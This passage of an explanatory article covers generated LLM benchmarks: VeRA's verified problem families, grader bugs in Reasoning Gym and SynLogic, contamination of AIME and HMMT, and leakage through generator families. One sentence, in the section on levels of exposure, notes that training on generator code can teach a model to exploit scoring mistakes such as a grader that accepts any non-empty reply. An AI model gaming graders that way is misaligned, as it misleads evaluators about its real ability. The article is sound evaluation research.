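VeRA can also change the calculation to make a problem harder. In a modified version of the apples problem, Alice buys m more apples after giving some away, so the answer becomes n − k + m. VeRA can no longer check the program against the original answer, so it needs another way to verify it.

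It tests each new question in five trials, run in random order. In each trial, GPT-5, now acting as a judge, sees the question with a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The proposed answer comes from the program in two trials and is a slightly altered number in the other three. The question passes if the judge gives the expected verdict in at least four trials.

A judge that approves all five answers would be right only twice, and one that rejects all five would be right three times, so neither could pass a question. Guessing at random would pass about 19% of questions. If the program's answer is wrong and the judge can solve the problem, the judge would normally reject all five answers. That would match only three of the expected verdicts, so the question would correctly fail.

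Cheng and colleagues tried the rule on 50 problems that people had also judged. It accepted one wrong answer and rejected three correct ones. Requiring all five verdicts would have accepted no wrong answers but rejected 14 correct ones. They chose the looser rule because experts would check the problems afterwards.

The judge is not fully independent, since GPT-5 also wrote the programs. If it misreads a question the same way both times, the wrong answer will pass. The judge may also fail to confirm a correct answer to a very hard problem. For Beyond-AIME, the test rejected 44% of the modified problems whose code had run without errors, and some of those were probably valid.

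A single model can be an unreliable judge. In a side experiment, GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning, judged proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, and only 55% of the answers it accepted were correct. When five copies with different instructions debated each answer, the figure rose to 92.5%, but each answer took up to 25 model calls. The experiment did not directly test VeRA's judge, which used an earlier model with more reasoning and five trials per question, but it suggests that debate would be a worthwhile replacement where experts are not available.

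### Why one check can cover many questions

Someone has to check the answer to every question in an ordinary benchmark, whereas in a family the same code computes every answer. If the formula is right for all allowed inputs and the template states everything the solver needs, every instance is right, including those not yet generated. Cheng and colleagues call this "correctness amortization" because the work of checking a family once is spread over all its later instances.

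The argument depends on the check holding for the whole range of inputs, which a few samples may not show. In the triangle family, 229 of the 400 pairs run without an error, and 19 of those are ambiguous. An expert who looked at two of those 229 pairs at random would have an 84% chance of seeing no ambiguous triangle.

An example from Khan and colleagues has a larger fault, which all five of their automatic tests missed. The source problem is to simplify (9 × 10⁸) ÷ (3 × 10³), and the answer is 300,000. The generated program divides correctly but then drops everything after the decimal point, which doesn't affect the answer to the source problem. But the generator picks both exponents at random from 1 to 10, and in 45% of draws the second is larger. The true answer is then a fraction below 1, and the program gives 0. Reading a few random draws would have exposed this, so automatic tests that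 rely on the source problem can't replace reading samples.

For VeRA, six experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in science and engineering solved the finished questions without seeing the code. They checked 220 questions that kept the original calculation, all from AIME and Beyond-AIME, and accepted every one. Eleven of these repeated source problems and 209 were new, so the error rate for newly generated questions is probably below 1.4%, or below 2% if each of the 149 families counts only once.

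Cheng and colleagues conclude that evaluators can use new draws from these families without checking them. That is reasonable for comparing models, since an error rate below 2% would rarely change a ranking. But the experts saw at most two draws from each family, so they could have missed a fault that appears only for unusual inputs. An evaluator who plans to draw thousands of instances should test the extremes of each range.

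No experts checked the GSM8K questions, but indirect evidence suggests that they are fairly clean too. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed 2.1% of the original questions but only 0.8% of the new ones, perhaps because rewriting removed some faulty wording. But GPT-5 wrote the new versions, so it may handle their wording more easily.

The modified problems did much worse. Experts accepted 1,733 of 2,299 at first, or 75.4%. After repairs the total rose to 2,187, or 95.1%.

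| Source | Modified problems | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 1,321 | 79% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 II | 84 | 88% | 99% |
| Beyond-AIME | 600 | 72% | 93% |
| AMO-Bench | 294 | 62% | 89% |

AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems chosen because strong models found them hard, needed the most repair. Some answer programs mishandled whole numbers or fractions at the edge of a range. Some questions could be read two ways, but the code followed only one. In others, the inputs removed the intended difficulty, as with the equilateral triangles.

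Generalising a problem can create an ambiguity that the source did not have. One AIME 2024 problem concerns a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I and whose circumscribed circle has centre O. The lines IA and OI are perpendicular, and the solver has to find AB × AC. VeRA's harder version allows other angles, for instance 60° with circles of radius 5 and 15. But two lines that cross at 60° also form an angle of 120°, so a question that specifies only a 60° crossing has two correct answers, 600 and 375. The source problem avoids this ambiguity because both angles are 90°. VeRA's answer program follows a fixed convention for the angle, and the question must include that convention too.

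Problems selected for difficulty failed the first expert check more often than unselected ones. For part of the collection, GPT-5 ranked up to five modified versions of each source problem by difficulty and kept the top one. On AMO-Bench, experts accepted 54% of these, compared with 64% of the others. This may be because a confusing question can easily look difficult.

A single fix to the code or wording corrects every later question drawn from the family. But a wrong answer program can also spoil every question drawn from it, whereas a wrong entry in a fixed answer key spoils only one. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend that experts check all modified problems before use. According to the *VeRA* abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the team has released its code and the checked problems, so others can look for mistakes the experts missed.

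### Errors in published generators

Hand-written generators have similar faults. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) confirmed serious errors in two public collections, all with default settings. The errors affect 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and nine generators from SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles.

| Task | Collection | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | Reasoning Gym | The scoring program accepts any answer that is not blank |
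| Polygon angles | Reasoning Gym | The question describes a shape that may not exist |
| Powers | Reasoning Gym | The question shows −2², but the stored answer is for (−2)² |
| Futoshiki | SynLogic | The signs in the puzzle can contradict the stored solution |

In the Game of Life task, the model must predict whether a pattern of cells will stop changing, and the correct answer is the word "True" or "False". The scoring program converts both this word and the model's reply to Boolean values before comparing them. Python converts any non-empty text to true, even the word "False", so any non-empty reply gets full marks, even a wrong one.

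The polygon task specifies a convex shape, so every angle must be less than 180°, but the generator only checks that the missing angle is greater than zero. If it gives three angles of a four-sided shape as 40°, 50° and 60°, the fourth would have to be 210°, which is impossible in a convex shape.

Futoshiki is a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between some of the cells. SynLogic's generator fills in a valid grid and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers, so each sign has a 50% chance of being wrong. With the usual four signs, the stored solution fits only one puzzle in 16.

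The Game of Life error gives every model full marks, which hides differences between them. If the scoring compares answers with the stored grid, the futoshiki error mostly lowers the scores of models that solve the puzzle correctly. In both cases, drawing more instances would reduce the random variation in the score but would not correct the error.

To find such errors, Sileo and colleagues had language models review the code. They also gave the easiest questions to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When it failed one, a stronger model and then a person checked the question, on the principle that a capable model rarely fails a very easy question unless something is wrong with it. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly rechecked questions that almost no model could solve. Neither method would catch a scoring program that accepts wrong answers, so Sileo and colleagues also recommend submitting known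 wrong answers, including nonsense, and making sure that they get no credit.

Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between collections is unfair, because they had repeatedly corrected their own generators before examining the others and knew whose code they were reading. But the errors are specific enough for anyone to reproduce, and their reviews had also found errors in their own tasks, including places where ordinary mathematical notation conflicted with Python.

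### Problems that resist this treatment

A registry needs a program that can compute the answer, or at least recognise a correct one. He et al. point out that checking is often much easier than solving. For example, a program can verify a completed Sudoku grid with a few simple rules.

Programs can't reliably generate or grade problems that ask for ordinary written proofs. A template can turn "Prove that √2 is irrational" into the same task for √3, but the proof has no numerical answer for a program to check. Unless the template excludes perfect squares, it could also produce √4, which makes the statement false. Formal proofs, which software can check, are a partial exception. In one Reasoning Core task, a model must choose the missing line of a proof written in Lean. The generator tries every option in advance and keeps the problem only if exactly one completes the proof.

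Conceptual questions are difficult to vary for a different reason. Replacing a number in a question about why a chemical reaction happens may change nothing, or may change the answer in a way that no simple formula captures. Cheng and colleagues tried VeRA on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and produced 871 new versions. Language models had to confirm the answers because no program could compute them. Each new question therefore needs its own check, which removes the main advantage of a registry. Srivastava and colleagues excluded tests of reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge from the start.

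Some competition problems with numerical answers also cause trouble. A program may have to try every case to find the answer, while the original problem called for an insight that made this unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this pushes modified olympiad problems towards small cases that a computer can search. For RV-Bench, Hong and colleagues dropped problems that they could not generalise or whose solvability they could not guarantee. AIME suits the method unusually well. Its answers are all whole numbers, and VeRA converted all 60 of the AIME problems it tried. A registry built from harder or more varied sources will over-represent problems that rely on calculation, and its scores will be poor evidence of performance on the rest.

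## How published competition problems leak into training

Evaluators can be certain that a model was not trained on a contest's problems only if its developer finished the model before the contest. Suppose three models come out in January, April and October 2026. The February 2026 AIME gives a clean score only for the January model. The February 2027 AIME will give clean scores for all three, but by then their developers will probably have replaced them.

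OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME and HMMT. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, it scored 86.7% on AIME and 67.5% on HMMT. By autumn, models released after the contests had reached 95% and 92.5%. Some of the rise reflects better models and some may reflect exposure to the problems, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### GPT-5.5 and the contests of early 2026

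GPT-5.5, which leads MathArena's May 2026 table, has the same problem. It got its highest scores on three contests from February and March, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives its release date as April 23. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.5*, lists a knowledge cutoff of December 1, 2025, before all three contests.

| MathArena test | Date of the problems | GPT-5.5's score | Timing |
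|---|---|---|---|
| Math Kangaroo 2025 | April 2025 | 95% | Before the cutoff |
| Apex | January–August 2025 | 80% | Before the cutoff |
| AIME 2026 | February 2026 | 97% | Between cutoff and release |
| HMMT 2026 | February 2026 | 97% | Between cutoff and release |
| USAMO 2026 | March 2026 | 98% | Between cutoff and release |
| ArXivMath | January–April 2026 | 74% | After the cutoff, mostly before release |

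The cutoff makes exposure to the 2026 contests less likely but doesn't rule it out. Developers train a model in stages, first on bulk text and then on smaller sets of tasks, such as problems with checkable answers. A knowledge cutoff usually applies to the bulk text, and the later stages can include newer material. Developers can also use a new contest to choose between versions of a model until shortly before release.

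The dates therefore show that the contest problems could have been in GPT-5.5's training data, but not whether they were. The result of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, suggests that any effect on the USAMO score was small. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, and its system card dates from March, the month of the contest.

Apex is more exposed than the 2026 contests because all its problems are older than the cutoff, so they could be in the bulk text itself. A set of very hard problems stays useful for longer, which also gives developers more time to train on it.

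### Was AIME 2024 easier, or had models seen it?

If a model does better on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, it may have seen the 2024 problems in training, or the 2024 exam may have been easier. Balunovic and colleagues used students' results to adjust for the difference in difficulty. In an invented example, the top tenth of students scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025. The method treats these two scores as equivalent, so a model that scores 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 75% on the 2024 exam, that is 15 points higher than expected.

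Repeating this at every level of student performance gives a line of equivalent scores. Many models scored above the line for AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, was about 40 points above it. Differences between the two years, measured by the same method, were much smaller for HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less likely to be in developers' training data because it is less well known.

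The method assumes that students and models find the same papers hard. If AIME 2024 included several problems that are easier for models than for students, every model would score too high even without a leak. A 10-point excess is only three problems, so such problems could explain some of the smaller differences. They can't easily explain the excess for QwQ-32B-Preview, which is about 12 of the 30 problems and far larger than other models'.

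The method could also underestimate contamination. It treats AIME 2025 as the clean test, but many of the models came out after February 2025 and may have trained on those problems too. If contamination raised both scores, the difference between them would reflect only part of its effect.

### Fresh versions of familiar problems

Cheng and colleagues tested models on well-known problems and on new instances of the same problems, generated with VeRA, to avoid comparing different contest years. They gave each question five times to 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The familiarity gap is the fall in accuracy from the well-known problems to the new instances.

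| Source | Hard for these models? | Widely circulated? | Original problems | New instances | Change in points | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | Yes | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | Yes | Much less | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | Yes | Yes, for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | Yes | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

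GSM8K and Beyond-AIME are the controls. Without them, the fall in AIME scores could mean that VeRA writes confusing questions or picks awkward numbers. GSM8K shows that rewriting does no general damage, but models can solve nearly all grade-school problems without remembering them, so it can't show what rewriting does to hard ones. Beyond-AIME tests this, because its problems are also hard and far fewer people use them. Scores there hardly moved. Even without the 11 problems that VeRA had to repeat unchanged, they would still have fallen by only about 1.2 points.

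Subtracting the change on Beyond-AIME from the change on AIME 2024 leaves a fall of 13.2 points, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to familiarity with particular problems.

Even with the controls, the new AIME instances may be harder than the originals. One source problem is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its vertices of one colour land where vertices of the other colour were. Solving it requires working through cases with up to four vertices of one colour, while VeRA's 12-vertex version requires cases with up to six. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but failed on the new version's case with five vertices of one colour. A student who had never seen the octagon problem would probably find the new version harder too.

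Another failure looks more like habit. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid but failed a version with a 1 × 2 grid because it treated the grid as 2 × 2, as if it still had to be square. Added difficulty is unlikely to explain this error.

Two further checks help a little. VeRA changed the problems from both AIME years by similar amounts, averaging 0.28 and 0.30 on a combined measure of changes in numbers and wording. But how much a problem changed is a poor guide to how hard the new version is. Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write the new versions instead of GPT-5. AIME 2024 scores fell by 12.8 and 15.1 points, and AIME 2025 scores by 6.9 and 6.3. So the result doesn't depend on GPT-5's style, although all three models started from the same 60 problems.

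The confidence interval for the drop in AIME 2024 scores, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation between models but not the uncertainty from having so few source problems. A drop of 14 points equals about four problems out of 30, so a few unusually difficult problem families could account for much of it.

GPQA-Diamond, the set of multiple-choice science questions, doesn't fit the explanation well. It is also well known and fairly hard, but the models averaged 79.3% on the original questions and 79.4% on the new ones. Cheng and colleagues exclude it as a control because no program computed the answers and the new questions kept the multiple-choice format. That is a fair reason to treat it separately, but the result still means that a popular, difficult benchmark doesn't always show a familiarity gap.

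The case for a real effect on AIME 2024 is strong because two studies found one using different methods. Balunovic and colleagues assume that students and models agree about which year was harder, while Cheng and colleagues assume that new instances are about as hard as the originals. If one assumption is wrong, the other study is unaffected. The size of the effect is less certain, and most of the models' ability is clearly genuine, since they still solved 70% of the new instances.

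Neither study proves that the problems were in any model's training data. Only the developers could check that.

### How familiarity changes rankings

Familiarity with the problems raises scores, and it can also distort the ranking when some models gain more from it than others. The gains were unequal on AIME 2024, where the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest fell by less than 3 points, from 48.7% to 46.0%, while MiniMax M2's fell by 29, from 84.7% to 55.7%.

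MiniMax M2 also had the largest fall on AIME 2025, nearly 20 points, but it lost only 2.4 points on Beyond-AIME, so it doesn't seem to have a general weakness with rewritten problems. A buyer comparing scores on the original AIME 2024 problems would have thought it slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 84.0%, but Claude led by 18 points on the new instances.

GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the new instances, but the models from fourth to twelfth place there were all within four points of each other, so a small change in score could move a model several places. The overall order was fairly stable. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and Gemini 3 Pro came first on both.

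### Why two years do not give a rate

The familiarity gap was twice as large for AIME 2024 as for AIME 2025, which had been public for a year less. This difference is not enough to conclude that a contest loses about seven points of reliability a year, because extending the same line would give AIME 2023 a gap of 21 points and AIME 2026 no gap, however long it stayed online.

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the rate. The two editions also differ in their problems as well as their age, and AIME 2024 was a popular test for reasoning models, which gave developers more reason to collect it or tune their models on it. Contamination may also increase in jumps, for example when somebody adds a contest to a widely used training set.

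To estimate a rate, researchers would need to follow one edition through several generations of models, or test the same models on many editions. Cheng and colleagues measured 16 models on two contest years. Their results are evidence that the older edition was less reliable for those models, but aren't enough to predict how many months a new edition will last.

### Similar problems from before the contest

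Even a model finished before the contest may have been trained on similar problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's web research tool, Deep Research, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. Including two that another researcher added, they list similar online versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly on question-and-answer sites.

The first AIME problem was to find the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Balunovic and colleagues matched the problem to a Quora question about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves the bases 21 and 49, which sum to 70. A model that had learned the online solution would only need to recognise the question in its new wording.

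Balunovic and colleagues say that these eight problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. The order of the problems supports this, since AIME problems generally get harder towards the end of each exam and none of the eight was among the last five on either exam. Strong models would probably have solved them anyway. A weaker model could have gained more, since eight problems are worth 27% of the score.

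The search weakens one argument for using contests. Balunovic and colleagues write that organisers check problems for originality, which ensures that similar ones have not appeared before, but their own findings show that this check is imperfect, especially for AIME. A search can also miss problems in printed books or in other languages, so the true number may be higher. However, finding a similar question online doesn't show that any particular model trained on it.

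### Do scores fall after the training cutoff?

Evaluators often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training cutoff. If the older problems leaked, accuracy should drop at the cutoff. LiveCodeBench, for example, reported clear drops in accuracy on programming problems.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) tested how much this sign depends on the wording of the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on theorems in the papers, each with a single answer that took several steps to reach. People checked the questions and rejected 47, leaving 1,643.

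Zhang and colleagues gave these to eight models from four families, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Accuracy rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). It rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject.

The team suspected that o4-mini had changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it. They therefore returned to 400 of the papers and wrote questions that kept each abstract's original wording but removed five important terms for models to fill in. They also tried multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, first in their original wording and then reworded by o4-mini.

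| Material | Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, questions written or reworded by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | o4-mini | −0.7 | +1.6 in mathematics, +3.7 in physics |
| arXiv papers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | +1.5 in mathematics, +5.1 in physics |
| arXiv papers | Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 | +4.1 in mathematics, +2.5 in physics |
| Wikipedia news | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |
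| Wikipedia news | GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
| Wikipedia news | GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |

The drops on the fill-in questions are small enough that, with about 2,000 blanks per model, each could be due to chance. Similar questions from an earlier collection of papers give better evidence, with drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models. The comparison also changes both the task and the wording, since filling in a missing term is very different from working through a problem.

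The news questions put the same task in two wordings, but a model should do worse on events after its training even if no test question leaked, because it can't know about them. GPT-4o mini's score also still fell by about five points when the questions were reworded.

The test on LiveCodeBench is the most relevant to competitions. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 of its programming problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing names, settings and test values but keeping the solution method. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but the reworded problems showed no such drop. The team presents this result as a graph without a statistical test, so it is good evidence that rewording can hide this sign of leakage, but not of how often it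 does.

In a last experiment, the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public. They selected 40 arXiv papers from that data and wrote one fill-in question and one multi-step question about each. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, had most influenced the model's answers.

| Position of the source paper | Fill-in questions | Questions written by a model |
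|---|---|---|
| Most influential document | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Among the three most influential | 100% | 25% |

The model had trained on all of these papers, but for three quarters of the multi-step questions, the source paper was not among the top three by influence. This shows that a question can come from a document in the training data without that document standing out as an influence. The experiment measured influence, so it doesn't show whether exposure raised the model's scores.

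An evaluator who finds no drop in accuracy after the cutoff therefore can't conclude that none of the test leaked into training. The rewording may have stopped the model from using what it remembered, so its score may be fairly accurate despite the exposure. Or the newer questions may be easier, which would hide the model's advantage on the older ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have risen for this reason, since arXiv may now receive more trivial papers.

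This matters for ArXivMath, whose questions a language model writes from abstracts in much the same way. If a model scored about as well on papers from before its training cutoff as on later ones, that would be weak evidence that it had not trained on the older papers. AIME and HMMT problems reach models in their original wording, so a drop in scores after the cutoff would be easier to see, but the evaluator would still have to allow for differences in difficulty between years.

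Cheng and colleagues propose a test that avoids both difficulties. An evaluator would take one set of problems from before all the models' training cutoffs and another from after them, then generate new instances of both. If familiarity causes the gap, accuracy should be lower on the new instances than on the originals only for the older set. If the new instances are harder, it should be lower for both sets. AIME 2026 would be a suitable newer set for the 16 models in their study, all released in 2025.

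## What a generated benchmark can still leak

A competition paper reaches every developer in the same wording within days. A problem registry avoids this by drawing new problems for each test, so training a model on last month's problems does not expose it to this month's. But both months' problems come from the same families, and a model can be trained on other problems from those families without seeing any in the test.

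### Three levels of exposure

A developer could learn three things about a problem family such as "How many positive integers below N are divisible by p but not by q?"

| What leaks | Example | What the model can gain | Does a new random seed help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact instance | The question with N = 5,000, p = 11 and q = 3, and its answer, 303 | Recall of the answer | Yes |
| The family | Other questions with the same wording and method | Practice in counting multiples and subtracting | No |
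| The generator's code | The template, generator and answer program | Unlimited practice over the exact range of inputs in the test | No |

A new random seed changes the numbers but not the method, the wording or the code. The code is the most useful of these to a developer. It supplies answers as well as questions, and training on it can also teach a model to exploit scoring mistakes, such as the one in the Game of Life task that gives full marks to any reply. A developer who has the code and knows the random seed can recreate the test.

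### How likely is an exact match?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that BeyondBench, their set of generated puzzles, is safe from exact matches with training data. They say every task has more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and random seed. If every combination is equally likely and gives a different problem, the probability that one training example matches a given test problem is at most 1 in 10¹⁵. The probability that a training corpus with fewer than 10¹² examples contains that problem is therefore below 1 in 1,000.

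The calculation is cautious in treating the whole corpus as draws from the family in question, since no real corpus contains a trillion queens puzzles. However, it covers only one test problem. In a test of 1,000 problems, the same assumptions allow a 63% chance of at least one match, but a single leaked problem would change the score by no more than 0.1 points.

More seriously, the argument counts combinations of settings and random seeds, but different seeds can produce the same problem. BeyondBench's queens task uses boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, with optional starting constraints. Without those constraints, there are only nine different problems, however many seeds the evaluator tries. Even the paper's own count for this task, 10¹² instances, is too small for the bound to rule anything out.

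The figure for Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, also looks too high. The paper gives more than 10¹⁸ instances, which vary in the number of disks (3 to 12), the random starting position and the letters that name the pegs. In the standard puzzle with three pegs, each disk can start on any peg and the order within a peg is fixed, so n disks have 3ⁿ starting positions, or 797,148 in total for 3 to 12 disks. Three different letters can name the pegs in 15,600 ways, so there are about 12 billion instances if the goal is always the same.

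The next table gives the same kind of count for four families. The figures in the last column are for a hypothetical developer who trains on a million random draws from the family.

| Family | Possible instances | Chance that the training data contains a given instance |
|---|---|---|
| Apples: subtract k from n, with 0 < k < n < 100, ignoring the names | 4,851 | Almost 100% |
| Counting question: N from 1,000 to 9,999, p and q different primes below 50 | 1.89 million | 41% |
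| Tower of Hanoi, as above | About 12 billion | 0.008% |
| Add eight numbers, each from −1,000 to 1,000 | About 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Practically zero |

The argument holds for the sums but not for the apple problems. Adding names to the apple problems would make that family look much larger, but a model that had learned all 4,851 subtractions could ignore the names.

Training data is also not a random sample of possible problems. In an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues give the chance of at least one test problem appearing among N training examples as 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where q is the probability that each example is a test problem. They acknowledge that popular sources and repeated copies raise q in practice.

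ZebraLogic, a fixed set of generated logic puzzles, has already leaked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its test set in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The enormous number of possible logic puzzles gives no protection once somebody copies the test file. Evaluators avoid this risk if they generate new problems after a model's training has ended and the set of possible problems is large.

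### Practice on the family

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from practising with a benchmark's generators. ArgGYM produces problems in defeasible reasoning, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In one task, the model gets a set of rules and conflicting arguments and must work out which claims stand. In another, it must change the rules so that a particular claim no longer stands.

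The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on newly generated problems whose random seeds were not used in any test. It then tested the model on the frozen benchmark, which stays the same for every model, and on a held-out set that had played no part in any training decision. Each set had 1,440 problems.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen benchmark | 20.8% | 52.7% |
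| Held-out set | 20.4% | 53.3% |

The model had not trained on any of these problems, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing. Comparing scores on the frozen and fresh sets would not have exposed the practice either, because both rose by about the same amount. In the paper's ranking, the trained model would overtake DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (45.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.5% at best).

The model had learned methods as well as answers, since it also gained 32 points on problems from levels beyond those it had practised. But little of the improvement carried over to other tests. Its scores on thirteen outside benchmarks changed by −0.8 to +5.4 points, and the largest gains came partly from finishing more answers within the length limit. Its scores on two other tests of defeasible reasoning, 70% and 50% before training, hardly changed. This was a single training run on one small model,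 so the size of the effect may differ in other runs or models.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar experiment with BeyondBench and drew a more favourable conclusion. Training Qwen2.5-7B on problems generated with random seed 123 raised its score on problems generated with seed 42 from 36.1% to 57.4%. Training the same model on the MATH test problems themselves raised its MATH score from 52.4% to 97.8%. The team presents the smaller rise on BeyondBench as evidence that the benchmark resists manipulation.

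The comparison shows that remembering exact answers helps more than practice, but a gain of 21 points is large enough to distort a ranking. On the hardest group of tasks, the trained model's score rose from 16.4% to 28.6%, slightly above the 27.2% of Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size that the team had not trained.

Developers have legitimate reasons to train models on such problems. Stojanovski and colleagues built the public generators in Reasoning Gym for this purpose. They write that the library removes concerns about memorisation because no two generated instances are identical, but a generator with a limited number of outputs can't guarantee that. In one of their training experiments, for example, a model reverses the letters of words, starting with three-letter words, of which there are at most 17,576. Even if every instance were unique, a high score on Reasoning Gym could come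 from practice on the same generators.

Developers will find this exposure hard to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test problem in different words, or teach the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No single filter they tried, among those developers commonly use, removed more than 6.5% of these examples, because most look for matching text.

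### Holding out draws or entire families

Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers can train on VeRA's families and still test on them, provided they document the exposure and hold some material out of training. They ran no experiment to measure how much this training raises scores. They describe two ways to divide the material between training and testing, and each way tests different abilities.

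Suppose a registry has 250 families. If a developer trained a model on the first 1,000 draws from each family and tested it on later ones, the score would measure how well the model handles new instances of computations it has practised. Training on 200 families and testing on the other 50 would instead measure how well it handles computations it has not practised.

Existing experiments suggest how much this choice matters.

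| Training material | Test | Model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgGYM | New draws from the same tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | +32.9 |
| BeyondBench | New draws from the same tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | +21.3 |
| Reasoning Gym tasks in one subject | A different task in that subject | Qwen2.5-3B | +2.0 to +11.7 |
| Reasoning Gym tasks in one subject | Tasks in other subjects | Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 to +29.1 |
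| Reasoning Gym mathematics | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | +0.5 |
| Reasoning Gym mathematics | MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | +9.7 |

The studies differ in their models and amounts of training, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Practice on the same tasks produced large gains in both studies that tested it. The effect on other tasks was much less predictable. The largest gain there, from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra after training on algorithms, suggests that some practice improves more general abilities. Part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which the training rewarded.

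Holding out problem families works only if they require different methods from the families used in training. For example, one family might involve finding numbers divisible by p but not by q, and another finding numbers divisible by exactly one of the two. A model trained on the first has little left to learn for the second.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as much as on the half whose rewrites it had trained on. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles did not help and sometimes lowered scores, while training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised scores on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%.

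They recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same subject as a control. If practice raises the main score but not the control score, the improvement is probably narrow. The model has to score well above chance on the control. For MuSR they used detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

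### Known methods and unfamiliar problems

Balunovic and colleagues prefer new competition problems to altered versions of old ones. They accept that altering a problem reduces its overlap with training data, but argue that some contamination remains because the altered version relies on the same reasoning patterns. They write that new competition problems require new high-level strategies.

Srivastava and colleagues take the opposite view. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as real learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. A model that has practised the counting question and then solves it for numbers it has never seen can do that kind of calculation, and people learn mathematics in much the same way.

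The disagreement is about what the score should measure. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a benchmark of altered mathematics problems, pairs simple changes, which leave the solution method intact, with hard changes, which require a different and more difficult method. A simple change to the counting question would be a new value of N. A hard change might ask for numbers that are divisible by 7 but do not contain the digit 7. Counting multiples and subtracting no longer solves the problem, so a model that only knows that method will fail.

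New problems drawn from the same family differ from one another only in simple ways, so a good score on them is evidence that a model can reliably carry out a known method. That may be all someone who needs routine calculations wants to know. It is much weaker evidence that the model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem. Contests test this better, but imperfectly, because some of their problems resemble older ones online.

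### Private families and secret random seeds

If an evaluator keeps the families and their code private, outsiders can't train on them directly. But outsiders also can't check them for the kinds of errors that reviewers have found in public generators.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content secret while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They base this on the SAT, a US university entrance test. The College Board keeps the questions in use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. A registry could similarly publish its list of topics and the error rates from expert checks.

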